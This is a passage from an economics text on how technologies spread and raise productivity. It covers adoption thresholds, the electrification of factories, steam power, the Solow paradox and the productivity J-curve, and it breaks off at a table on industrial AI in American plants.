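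Alan Olmstead, another economic historian, objected in the 1970s that farmers shared reapers. Two neighbours with 25 acres each could clear a 40-acre threshold by buying one together. This weakens David's explanation of the reaper, which assumed that a farmer could neither buy part of a machine nor easily hire one. If sharing was easy, farm size can't explain much of the delay, and improvements to the machine or the slow spread of news must explain more of it. The objection is less damaging to the threshold model in general, because sharing has its own drawbacks, such as neighbours' grain ripening at about the same time, and these also differ between farms. The relevant threshold would then be the acreage a group of neighbours could manage together.

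### Waiting for a better version

A buyer who knows about a machine and would profit from it today may still do better to wait. Nathan Rosenberg argued in a 1976 essay on expectations that a firm expecting rapid improvement has reason to hold off, because whatever it buys now will soon be out of date.

David sets out a version of this argument that he developed with Trond Olsen. The buyer compares what a short delay would cost with what it would save. Delay costs the profit that the machine would have earned in the meantime. It saves the interest on the purchase price, plus whatever the price falls by. (An improvement in quality at the same price has the same effect as a fall in price.) The buyer should purchase at the moment when:

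yearly benefit = interest rate × price + yearly fall in price

Suppose a machine costs €100,000, lasts forever and can't be resold, and the interest rate is 5%. A large bakery would gain €12,000 a year from it. If the price is steady, waiting a year saves only €5,000 in interest, so the bakery should buy at once. If the price is falling by 10% a year, waiting saves about €15,000, so the bakery should wait until the price reaches €80,000. A small bakery that would gain only €3,000 a year should wait much longer. The table shows how long each should wait if the price falls continuously.

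| Yearly fall in price | Large bakery waits | Small bakery waits |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 years | forever |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 16.1 years |
| 30% | 3.6 years | 8.2 years |

Faster improvement can therefore delay adoption, mainly among users for whom the technology would already be profitable, but it leads other users to adopt sooner. Whether overall diffusion slows depends on how many users are in each group.

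American farmers took from about 1910 to 1960 to replace their horses with tractors, and the case is a well-known test of whether slow adoption can be rational. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri showed that a model without ignorance or other obstacles to adoption can reproduce this pace. Tractors kept improving throughout the period, but in their account low farm wages were the more important reason for the delay. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so they became uneconomic only once labour was expensive. The case is therefore better evidence that people adopt a technology once it becomes profitable for them than that they wait for it to improve.

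Waiting makes sense only when a purchase is hard to reverse. A firm that rents an AI model by the month loses little if a better one comes out, because it can switch. A firm has more reason to wait if it would have to rebuild its software and retrain its staff around one model.

Waiting can also slow the improvement that buyers are waiting for. Manufacturers learn partly by producing and selling machines, so if everyone holds back, the machines improve slowly. In David and Olsen's model, diffusion can stop before everyone has adopted, or even fail to start when it would have sustained itself once enough firms had bought. This was less of a problem with hybrid corn, because a farmer in Iowa had nothing to gain from waiting for seed bred for Alabama.

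### Why the curve doesn't reveal its cause

An S-shaped curve can't show which of these models is true, since contagion and a falling threshold can give exactly the same formula. A logistic curve can even arise when no firm switches technology. Suppose bakeries with machines have lower costs and reinvest their profits, so they grow faster than bakeries without. Their share of all bread then follows a logistic curve, and *b* is the difference between the two growth rates. David describes a model of this kind, borrowed from population genetics.

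Mansfield's results can be explained in more than one way. According to David, the strong effect of profitability came from techniques that required expensive fixed equipment, and Mansfield's measures of the firms were probably correlated with their scale of production. Large firms may have adopted the equipment first because they gained more from it, rather than because they had heard about it sooner.

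The choice of region also affects the slope. Hybrid corn spread quickly within each state but started at different dates, so a single curve for the whole country is much flatter than most of the state curves. Using the national slope to measure how quickly farmers learned, or how much they gained, would underestimate both. Many real curves are also asymmetrical. Metcalfe notes that the steepest point often comes before half the users have adopted, and that this may simply be because prices, profits or the ceiling changed along the way. The older technology may improve too, as sailing ships did in competition with steam.

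Telling the models apart requires data on individual users. The threshold model predicts that those with the most to gain adopt first, and that a sudden price cut brings in a group of new users at once. The contagion model predicts that people adopt after contact with other users, and that a price cut has no effect on people who have never heard of the product. Both mechanisms seem to have shaped the spread of hybrid corn, since farmers experimented before committing and the level at which adoption stopped rising varied with the quality of the land.

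The right policy depends on which model applies. If potential users lack information, a government can speed up diffusion with demonstrations and advice, as American agricultural officers did. If the technology isn't yet profitable for the remaining users, publicity won't persuade them, but cheaper credit, a rental market or a subsidy might. A subsidy may also be justified when buyers are waiting, because each early purchase helps manufacturers improve the product for everyone else. But it has to start immediately, since announcing a subsidy for next year gives buyers another reason to wait.

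How to forecast adoption depends on what drives it. If adoption spreads purely by contagion and its ceiling is known, the first part of the curve is enough to predict the rest. If people adopt only once their gain exceeds the cost, the forecast also depends on future costs and on how much the remaining users would gain, and adoption stops if costs stop falling. If buyers are holding off, the forecast depends on what they expect.

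Early data are also nearly useless for estimating the ceiling. At 2% adoption, a technology that will stop at 30% of firms grows only about 5% more slowly than one with the same *b* that will reach every firm. Curves fitted to the first years of AI adoption share this weakness.

### Amount of use has no natural ceiling

The share of households with a car cannot exceed 100%, but the number of cars per household and the distance people drive can keep rising. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, tested whether the logistic curve also fits such quantities. They collected data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries, mostly as amounts per person, such as phones, computers or kilometres flown. They fitted a logistic curve to each of 5,700 technology-country pairs.

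The curve described 3,507 of the pairs (62%) badly. In 23% of all pairs, the computer could not find a best-fitting curve, probably because the data did not bend enough. In others, the fitted curve dated a country's adoption of a technology before its invention or long after people there had begun using it. Television in Sweden, for example, grew fastest at the start and then slowed, so it had no flat beginning for the S to match. Where a fit was possible, R², the standard measure of fit, was above 0.90 in 92% of cases. But R² will be high for any two series that rise over time, even if their shapes differ.

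The 62% depends partly on judgement. It includes 1,171 pairs that Comin and colleagues excluded because they thought the technology had no fixed ceiling, as with cars or air travel. Without these, the failures fall to 41% of all pairs, which is still too many for the logistic to be a general law of use. The finding doesn't contradict Griliches, who measured a share of acreage. Modern crop varieties, measured as a share of farmland, were among the technologies that did roughly follow an S.

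The studies of countries' adoption lags also measured how much technologies were used, and they fitted a different curve to those amounts. A logistic curve may therefore reasonably describe how many firms use AI, but there is no reason to expect one for the number of questions they ask it or the computing power they consume.

### From the speed of diffusion to economic growth

The logistic curve can be used to calculate how much a spreading technology can add to growth in any one year. The share of adopters is 10% when b × (t − h) equals −2.197 (the natural logarithm of one ninth), and 90% when it equals +2.197. Adoption therefore takes 4.39/b years to rise from 10% to 90%. It rises fastest when the share is 50%, at a rate of b × ½ × ½, or b/4, a year.

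If a technology gives each user a one-time productivity gain of 10%, national productivity will also be 10% higher once everyone has adopted it. In any year before then, national productivity grows by roughly a tenth of that year's rise in the adoption rate.

| Years from 10% to 90% adoption | *b* | Steepest yearly rise in adoption, points | Most it adds to yearly productivity growth, points |
|---|---|---|---|
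| 5 | 0.88 | 22 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.11 | 2.7 | 0.27 |

Those are the peak years. As adoption rises from 10% to 90%, the same technology adds an average of 0.8 points a year to productivity growth if the rise takes ten years, and 0.2 points if it takes forty. Productivity ends up 10% higher either way, but the slower gain would be hard to detect among the normal fluctuations in national statistics. A technology that raised productivity by 30% would add about three times as much each year over the same period. People who disagree about AI's effect on growth may therefore disagree about the size of the gain, the speed of diffusion, or both.

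This arithmetic is slightly too simple, because David shows that growth peaks a little after adoption is rising fastest. As output moves to the new technique, fewer workers are needed to produce the same total, so each further shift saves a larger fraction of the remaining workforce. The difference is negligible for a productivity gain of 10%, since by his formula growth peaks when the new technique accounts for 51% of output. For a technique that makes workers two and a half times as productive, the peak comes at 61%. If users also get better at the technique as it spreads, the peak is higher and comes later still.

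A more serious limitation is the assumption that every firm gets the full 10% gain on the day it starts using the technology. The table also treats adopters' share of firms as their share of output. Large firms often adopt first, which would bring the gains forward, but firms also take time to extend a technology to all their work. According to Metcalfe, Mansfield studied 30 American railways that switched from steam to diesel locomotives and found that over 70% took more than eight years to complete the change, and a tenth took more than 14. A survey would have counted each of them as an adopter from its first diesel engine. The gains come later still if a firm has to reorganise before it can benefit from the technology.

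## Steam, electric motors and computers: from adoption to productivity

American factories began to run machines with electric motors in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The steam engine had taken even longer to raise growth, and by the late 1980s economists were asking why computers had not raised it. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) suggested that the history of the electrified factory could explain the delay. Factories had to reorganise around the motor before they gained much from it, and he thought computers might need a similar period of reorganisation.

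### From shafts to motors

Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system using reports by engineers who worked with it. The engine or wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Other belts ran through holes in the ceilings to the floors above, and fire could spread through them.

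All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were working. Turning them used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. Workers had to tighten the belts and fill the oilers, often thousands of them in a large plant. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

The first electric factories kept all of this and replaced only the engine. In 1895, the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, had one motor in its basement that drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts, and another that drove 500. Electricity made sense because wires brought the mill power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor stayed the same.

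In the 1890s, some manufacturers began giving each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting, and its managers could stop one workshop while the others ran. Factories that changed to group drive typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. However, fuel usually made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

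Unit drive, which put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts, brought much larger gains. Manufacturers could place machines in the order that work passed through them. With no shafts or belts in the way, overhead cranes could carry heavy parts anywhere in the building. Machines ran at a steadier speed because no belts slipped, and a firm could extend its factory without stopping production to rehang the shafts. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that the buildings could be lighter because their walls no longer had to support heavy shafting.

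In 1901, the electrical engineer Francis Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric motors often raised output by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. A 25% rise in output cuts the machines and labour needed for each unit by a fifth, a far larger saving than factories could make by burning less coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts. These reports probably overstate the benefits, since they came from firms that had chosen to convert, and Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors.

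### Why the gains took forty years

The table compares the spread of electric power in American manufacturing with the growth of productivity, using the figures that Devine collected.

| | 1899–1909 | 1909–1919 | 1919–1929 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric share of the power that drove machines | under 5% to 25% | 25% to 53% | 53% to 78% |
| Change in output per hour of work | +14% | +12% | +72% |
| Change in output per unit of capital | −15% | −18% | +52% |

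The electric share rose by between 20 and 28 percentage points in each decade, but productivity surged only in the last, the 1920s. If factories had gained from motors as soon as they installed them, productivity should have grown about as fast in the 1910s as in the 1920s.

In the 1920s, manufacturers increased their output by 64% while using 5% fewer hours of work and 8% more capital. David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew 5.3% a year in that decade, compared with 0.2% a year in the 1910s. The year 1919 is an awkward dividing line, because the economy was still recovering from the war. But annual figures for output per hour show a similar break, with trend growth rising from 1.5% a year between 1899 and 1914 to 5.1% between 1919 and 1929.

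The most likely reason for the timing is that most early motors turned shafts. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which factories used group drive and which used unit drive, so Devine uses engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the supply of electricity to infer that unit drive became the usual form only after the First World War.

David and Wright attribute the slow pace of electrification before the 1920s largely to old buildings. Suppose an old shaft-driven factory makes shirts for 90 cents each in wages, cloth and fuel. A new electric factory would make them for 70 cents, but building and equipping it would add 25 cents a shirt, for a total of 95 cents. The old factory's owner does better to keep it, because he has already paid for it. A newcomer has to pay for a building either way, so he chooses the electric one. Electric power therefore spread mainly as firms built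 new plants, and they built many in the 1920s.

Motors were also expensive. A motor that drove a group of machines had to meet only their average load, plus a safety margin, because the machines rarely all needed full power at once. With unit drive, each motor had to handle its own machine's maximum load, so total motor capacity was often five to seven times as large. Savings on energy, upkeep and materials probably outweighed this expense in many factories, but only slightly, so the case for unit drive depended on gains in output that manufacturers could not easily predict.

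Cheap electricity also arrived late. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919, they bought electricity for 57% of it from utilities, whose prices had fallen substantially in real terms since about 1914. Utilities had switched to steam turbines, which became more economical with size, and had joined local systems into regional networks. Large networks became easier to finance after the states took over most of the regulation of utilities from town governments. Small firms that had rented floor space and a share of a drive shaft's power in someone else's building could now set up their own factories.

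Machines and skills also had to adapt. Toolmakers had always designed their machines for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Engineers disagreed about which system was better. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer thought it was hard to choose without knowing all of a factory's operating conditions. Many manufacturers had no engineer to advise them, so in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend them motors and plan the installation free of charge.

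These causes reinforced one another, and nobody can divide the forty years neatly among them. A manufacturer who built a new plant in 1905 avoided the problem of an old building, but might still find no utility to supply him with power and few machines designed for electric motors.

### Other explanations of the 1920s

David and Wright think electricity was only part of the explanation for the surge. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which suggests causes that affected the whole sector. One was that labour became more expensive. More than a million European immigrants arrived each year in the decade before 1914, but the war and then the laws of 1921 and 1924 stopped most of this immigration. Hourly industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective about whom they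 hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Henry Ford's moving assembly line, which he openly explained to other manufacturers, also spread through industry.

In an earlier paper, David and Wright compared industries and found that those that adopted unit drive most widely in the 1920s also accelerated most. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, reports that this relationship implies that unit drive contributed 2.4 percentage points a year, or just under half of the growth in manufacturing. Even that estimate could be too high, because industries that were growing fast for other reasons built more new factories, which tended to have unit drive.

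Britain's experience suggests that electric motors and expensive labour were not enough to produce a productivity surge on the American scale. Real labour costs rose at about the same rate in the two countries between 1913 and 1924, and by the end of the 1930s British factories were as fully electrified as American ones. In every branch of British manufacturing, output rose faster than capital between 1924 and 1937, which fits the theory that motors save capital. But total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year over that period, up from 0.6% before the war. Britain also had an overvalued currency and was losing export markets, which may explain part of the difference.

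Japan's record supports electrification as a cause, because productivity growth sped up there without an end to mass immigration. The economist Ryoshin Minami estimates that Japanese manufacturing productivity grew by 2.2% a year from 1908 to 1920, 4.3% in the 1920s and 2.2% again in the 1930s. Older estimates show slower growth in the 1920s than in the years before and after. David and Wright trust Minami's figures more because they allow for changes in working hours and in the use of capital, but the evidence is fairly weak because it depends on which estimates are used. David and Wright also suggest that the war delayed the reorganisation of American factories, so part of the American surge was catching up.

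Electrification was therefore probably a large cause of the American surge, but the figure of 5.3% a year overstates the effect of motors alone.

### Quick gains in single factories

Another objection is that the delay appears only in national totals. Crocker reported gains in 1901, nearly two decades before the surge. In Japan, Minami found that weaving factories with electric motors were already more profitable in 1910 than those with steam or petroleum engines, and that small factories earned about the same extra return as large ones. Electric motors allowed many small weavers who could not have afforded a steam engine to replace hand looms with power looms at once.

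The objection is largely right. The forty years mostly reflect how long it took for enough factories to get cheap power and new buildings, rather than how long a typical factory needed to learn to use its motors. A factory designed around unit drive could become more productive quickly, while one that used a motor to turn its old line shafts might wait decades for the same gains. A shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with electricity in 1962.

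Countries that adopt a technology later can also have a shorter delay between adoption and productivity gains. Japan bought motors and methods that others had already tested, and many of its factories had never had steam engines to replace. By 1930, its industry had moved to electric power more completely than America's.

### Steam and the effect of a small share

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates that steam added only 0.01 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth before 1800, and 0.02 points from 1800 to 1830. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points between 1830 and 1850 and peaked at 0.38 points between 1850 and 1870, when railways accounted for about two thirds of it.

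Steam power spread slowly mainly because early engines were expensive to run. In 1830, British water wheels still supplied as much power as steam engines did, and a unit of steam power in a Lancashire textile mill cost the same as it had in 1800. High-pressure engines, which burned much less coal, became economical in textile mills only after a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. The annual cost of one horsepower fell from about £20 in 1830 to £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Water was cheaper for many of the factory owners who kept their water wheels in 1820, so their choice was mostly not due to ignorance of steam or slowness to reorganise.

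Even a fast-growing technology adds little to national growth while it is a small part of the economy. To estimate the contribution of new equipment, Crafts multiplies the growth of that equipment per worker by the share of national income that its owners receive:

contribution to growth = share of income × growth of equipment per worker

British steam horsepower per worker, excluding railways, grew by 4.3% a year from 1760 to 1800. Engines accounted for only 0.1% of national income, so they added 0.1% × 4.3%, or 0.004 percentage points, to annual growth in output per worker. From 1870 to 1910, horsepower per worker grew slightly more slowly, at 3.9% a year, but engines' share of income had risen to 2.2%, so their contribution was about twenty times as large, at 0.09 points a year.

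The same rule applies to improvements in how an industry works. To calculate the national effect of unit drive, Crafts multiplies the 2.4 points it added in manufacturing by manufacturing's share of the economy, roughly 30%, to get 0.7 points. A technology that transforms one sector can raise national growth only in proportion to that sector's share of the economy, unless it also improves what other sectors do.

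Steam may have had such wider effects, and the formula leaves them out. To see how much they could matter, Crafts credits steam with all the growth in total factor productivity in cotton, wool and iron, the industries that used it most. This adds at most 0.22 points a year between 1780 and 1860. The true figure is almost certainly lower, because inventors had designed the famous spinning machines of the eighteenth century for other sources of power.

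His estimates also don't show how much poorer Britain would have been without steam, since investors would have put their money into something else. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann calculated that national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without Watt's version of the steam engine.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet productivity had grown slowly since the early 1970s. David's article addressed this puzzle, which became known as the Solow paradox.

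Crafts proposes a simpler answer, that economists expected too much too soon. He applied one method to steam, electricity and information technology (computers, software and communication equipment).

| Technology | Years | Contribution to yearly growth, points | Share of growth in output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 4% |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–1830 | 0.01 | 2% |
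| Steam, Britain | 1830–1860 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–1929 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Information technology, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 | 30% |
| Information technology, United States | 1991–1995 | 0.79 | 55% |
| Information technology, United States | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

On these figures, information technology was already contributing more in Solow's day than steam ever had, and about as much as electricity did between 1899 and 1929. Part of the lead exists because American statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality improvements, which nobody has done for steam engines or motors. Without that adjustment, the pre-1995 computer figures would be up to 0.2 points lower.

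This answer is incomplete because the method assumes that a computer earns its owner a normal return, and so counts computers as contributing to growth whether or not they make a firm work better. Solow's remark matters most for the growth that remains after economists subtract that return, where the computer's effect was hard to find. Crafts accepts this, and writes that if there was a paradox, it was the absence of the wider gains that electricity had brought to factories in the 1920s.

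Growth in American output per hour then rose from about 1.5% a year in the first half of the 1990s to 2.4% a year from 1996 to 2001. Part of the increase came from making computers and chips more efficiently, and a larger part came from buying more of them. It's less clear whether the firms that used computers had also become more efficient. In estimates that ended in 2000, total factor productivity outside the computer industry grew by 1.1% a year, more than double its rate before 1996. In a revised version that included 2001, it grew by only 0.5% a year, slightly less than in the early 1990s.

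The acceleration ended in the mid-2000s, before the financial crisis. The economist Chad Syverson calculated that output per hour in the United States grew 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% from 2005 to 2015. The surge of the 1920s had also lasted about ten years, after which growth in manufacturing productivity fell to just under 2% a year. A one-time gain raises growth only while a technology is spreading, so such surges would be expected to end, although the Depression also contributed to the fall after 1929.

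Evidence from individual firms supports David's view that reorganisation mattered. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. When they compared each firm with itself a year earlier, computers had added about as much to output as they cost. In comparisons over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the difference to changes in how firms organised work, which took years and cost far more than the machines.

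They describe a manufacturer of medical products that installed flexible, computer-controlled equipment but gained little because its workers kept to the routines of the old machines. The firm eventually moved the equipment to a new site with hand-picked young workers, and productivity there rose so much that managers had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in. Factories that adopted electric motors had similarly benefited from new buildings. However, well-managed firms may both buy more computers and reorganise more successfully, so the long-run figure could include some of the benefits of good management. Economists have since built a formal model of this hidden investment in reorganisation.

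### How far three cases can be generalised

Crafts estimates that about 80 years passed between Watt's engine and steam's main effect on productivity, and about 40 years between the first power stations and electricity's main effect. For computers, the delay was about 25 years if counted from the microprocessor in 1971. Each delay was shorter than the last, but the pattern may not hold for the next general-purpose technology.

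The delays before steam engines, electric motors and computers raised productivity had different causes. Steam engines needed decades of improvement before they were cheaper than water wheels. Motors worked well by 1900, but factories, utilities and toolmakers had to change around them. Computers improved very quickly throughout, but for many years they made up only a small share of the economy. A single number for "the lag" combines the time to improve a machine, the time to build things around it and the time to buy enough of it to matter. The total could be very different for another technology.

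The starting dates are also debatable, as they were for the time from invention to market. If measured from the 1940s, computing would have the second-longest delay, after steam. Like Enos's inventions, the three technologies are all successes, so they cannot show how often a promising technology fails to raise productivity. All three delays were measured in the country that led in the technology at the time, although Japan's experience with motors shows that later adopters can move faster.

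Steam engines, electric motors and computers were each in commercial use for at least two decades before they had their largest measured effect on growth. The number of adopters would have been a poor predictor of when that effect would come.

### Engineering skills and national gains

Britain and the United States ended up with equally electrified factories but very different gains. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a general explanation for such differences. He argues that the larger advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology across the most sectors, even if others invent more. Many scholars have argued instead that a country gets ahead by dominating the new industries of its day and collecting the profits. In Ding's view, spreading a technology widely requires many competent engineers and close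 ties between schools and industries, more than a few brilliant scientists.

He tests the argument on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain had more mechanics who could build and repair iron machinery than France, whose best engineering schools served a small elite. In the second, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained mechanical engineers in large numbers and spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its industries. In the third, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chip from the 1980s, but it did not overtake the United States, which trained more software engineers and used computers in more parts of its economy.

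The steam estimates fit the first case reasonably well. Since steam contributed almost nothing to growth before 1830, Britain's early lead must have come from something else, plausibly skill with machinery in general. The electric motor fits less well. The United States overtook Britain before 1914, when motors had not yet raised productivity much, so Ding relies on machine tools for that period.

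David and Wright suggest that American workers in the 1920s were better suited to the electrified factory than British workers, partly because so many had been to high school. Employers mostly wanted people who could read, do arithmetic and learn one routine after another, rather than people with specific technical knowledge. This supports the idea that widespread skills help a country gain from a technology, though these skills came from general schooling as much as from engineering courses.

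Japan is a problem for a strict version of the theory. By 1930 its factories had used borrowed technology to adopt electric power more completely than American factories had, yet the country was still much poorer than the United States. Spreading one technology widely evidently does not make up for a late start in many others. Japan's slow growth in the 1990s is also hard to attribute to a lack of software engineers, because share and property prices had collapsed at the start of the decade and left its banks with bad loans.

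Ding's cases show convincingly that leading in invention is not enough to lead in productivity. They are weaker evidence that engineering education made the difference, since growing industries also give countries more reason to open engineering schools. Separating cause from effect would require examples of countries that expanded such training for reasons unrelated to their industries, and there are few in three contests between great powers.

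## Complementary investment and the productivity J-curve

American factories needed new buildings, machine tools and skills before electric motors made them much more productive. Complementary investment is economists' term for spending on whatever else a technology needs to deliver its benefits. Firms tend to do too little of it because other firms receive part of the gain. Statisticians also overlook much of it, so measured productivity can be too low while firms are investing and too high afterwards.

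### Makers and users wait for each other

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who coined the term "general-purpose technologies", explained why these technologies may develop too slowly. Motors and the machines built around them make each other more valuable, but neither the motor maker nor the machine builder receives the whole gain from its own work. The motor maker can charge more for a better motor, but its customers keep part of the benefit. The more it charges, the less they gain by redesigning their machines.

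Suppose a motor maker and a machine builder can each spend €10 million on development, and they split any gain equally. The gain is €12 million if only one invests and €36 million if both do, because each improvement makes the other more useful. A firm that invests alone gets back €6 million and loses €4 million, even though the two firms make a combined profit of €2 million. If both invest, each makes a profit of €8 million. Each should therefore invest only if it expects the other to, so both may wait for years.

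Even after both firms have started innovating, they stop too early. Another refinement that costs €3 million and adds €5 million to the joint gain is worth making, but the firm that pays for it receives only €2.5 million. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that ordinary market dealings between the two sides lead to "too little, too late" innovation in both.

A firm's investment can also benefit firms in other industries. A lathe builder who buys motors enlarges the market for them, which gives the motor maker more reason to improve them. Makers of kneading machines then get better motors too, but the lathe builder has no reason to consider this benefit. Similarly, a hospital that reorganises its records for a language model pays for all the work itself, but the model's developer and any hospital that copies the method also benefit.

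Two firms could solve the problem by merging, but no company can merge with every industry that uses motors. A large early customer can help. In the early 1960s, the US armed forces and the space programme bought integrated circuits that were still too expensive for most civilian products, which gave manufacturers a reason to improve them. Advance notice of what the next version will do also helps, since each side otherwise has to guess what the other will have ready. How much innovation the economy loses depends on how the two sides divide the gains, because a machine builder who keeps nine tenths of the gain from a redesign already has good reason to do it.

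### Why output may fall first

*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1994) includes complementary investment in a model of economy-wide growth. In the model, general-purpose technologies arrive one after another, and each starts a cycle with two phases. In the first phase, workers move from making goods to developing the inputs that the new technology needs, while producers keep using the old one. Output and productivity grow slowly or fall. The second phase begins when enough of these inputs exist for producers to switch to the new technology, and growth rises.

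A new technology does not have to cause a slump. The result depends on four assumptions:

- The new technology arrives without complements, and those of the old technology don't fit it.
- The number of workers is fixed, so anyone who develops complements stops making goods.
- The new technology is not worth using until the number of complements passes a threshold.
- Measured output leaves out the development work, or values it at less than the goods the same people would have made.

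If any of these is false, the slump is smaller or disappears. The third does not hold for the Japanese weavers who could run power looms as soon as they bought a motor. The second also limits how deep the slump can be. If 3% of all workers moved from production to research, output would fall by only about 3%, and only once. A slowdown lasting decades would require many ordinary employees, as well as researchers, to spend time away from production.

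*Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996) models industries that adopt at different times. Each adoption starts its own two-phase cycle, and sustained growth comes only at the end of the sequence. This seems closer to the history of electrification, although American manufacturing fits the milder version of the first phase better, because its output per hour grew slowly in the two decades before 1919 but did not fall.

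### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, examine how official statistics record this kind of investment. A firm that retrains its staff or redesigns its processes creates something of lasting value, called an intangible asset. As with the bakers who spent a month learning to use their machine, national accounts record the hours but omit most of what those hours produced. When the asset later helps the firm produce more, the accounts record the extra output but not the asset that contributed to it. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level at first and later rises above it, a pattern called the productivity J-curve.

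A hypothetical firm makes 100 units with 100 hours of work and no other inputs. One year, it moves ten of those hours to redesigning its processes and reports 90 units. Afterwards it makes 115 units with the same 100 hours. The firm gave up ten units of output for the redesign. If the redesign loses its value evenly over five years and the firm needs a 5% return on it, it must yield 2.5 units in its first year, two to cover the loss of value and 0.5 for the return.

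| | Before | Redesign year | First year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Units reported | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Redesign work, valued at its cost | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Cost of using the redesign | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Corrected productivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.125 |

Measured productivity is 10% too low in the redesign year, when the firm was as productive as before but part of what it produced was for its own use. The next year it is slightly too high. The workers do make 1.15 units an hour, but total factor productivity should exclude the part of that output that comes from the firm's investment in the redesign. Measured growth is much further off. Between the last two columns, measured productivity rises by 28% and corrected productivity by 12.5%.

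If the firm then spends two hours every year renewing the redesign, its accounts leave out two units of output and about 2.5 units of input, and the two errors nearly cancel. The size of the error therefore depends less on how much a firm invests in intangible assets than on how fast that investment is changing. For one type of equipment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' equation is:

g* − g = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

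- *g** is the true growth rate of total factor productivity, and *g* is the measured rate.
- *I* is the amount of the equipment that firms buy in a year, and *z* is its price per unit.
- *λ* is the value of one unit once it is installed, including the training and redesign that go with it. The first bracket is therefore the value of the hidden assets that come with each dollar of equipment.
- *Y* is measured output, so *zI/Y* is the share of output that firms spend on the equipment.
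- *g_I* is the growth rate of that spending, and *g_K* is the growth rate of the capital stock.

(With several types of equipment, each has its own term, and the error is their sum.)

Suppose that each dollar of software comes with nine dollars of hidden assets, and that software spending is 2% of output. If this spending grows by 10% a year and the capital stock by 6%, official statistics understate productivity growth by 9 × 0.02 × 0.04, or about 0.7 percentage points. If spending growth later slows to 3% while the capital stock still grows by 6%, the statistics overstate productivity growth by about 0.5 points. The error is zero once the two rates are equal.

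Nobody can observe *λ* directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from the stock market. They attribute any excess of a company's market value over its recorded assets to hidden assets. Each dollar of accumulated research and development added between about two and three dollars to a company's market value. They had no comparable company data for software, so they assumed a figure of around ten dollars, slightly below an earlier estimate for computers.

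Research needed almost no correction because spending on it had grown steadily for decades, but software needed a large one. In the 2021 published version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity in the United States was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. The gap had been 11.3% at the end of 2004, which implies that official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period. But hidden investment doesn't explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004. In the 2018 draft, the correction made the slowdown larger because it raised growth more in the decade before 2004 than afterwards. For AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found effects that were "small but growing".

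These estimates depend on share prices being accurate. A company with few competitors can have a high market value because it charges high prices, rather than because it has hidden assets. If investors are too optimistic, the estimates would also include hidden assets that don't exist. The results for software also depend on the assumed figure of ten dollars.

### AI in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for a J-curve inside individual businesses. They worked with the US Census Bureau to collect data on AI use in manufacturing in 2017 and 2021. They studied systems for prediction and control, such as cameras that spot defects, software that forecasts sales or machine failures, and robots that use AI. The data predate ChatGPT, so they contain almost nothing about generative AI. About 23% of plants used any AI in 2021,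 most of them for only a small part of their work.

McElheran and colleagues made three comparisons. The table shows the difference in total factor productivity that went with one standard deviation more AI use.

| Comparison | Years | Difference in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Between plants with similar characteristics | 2021 | −1.3% |
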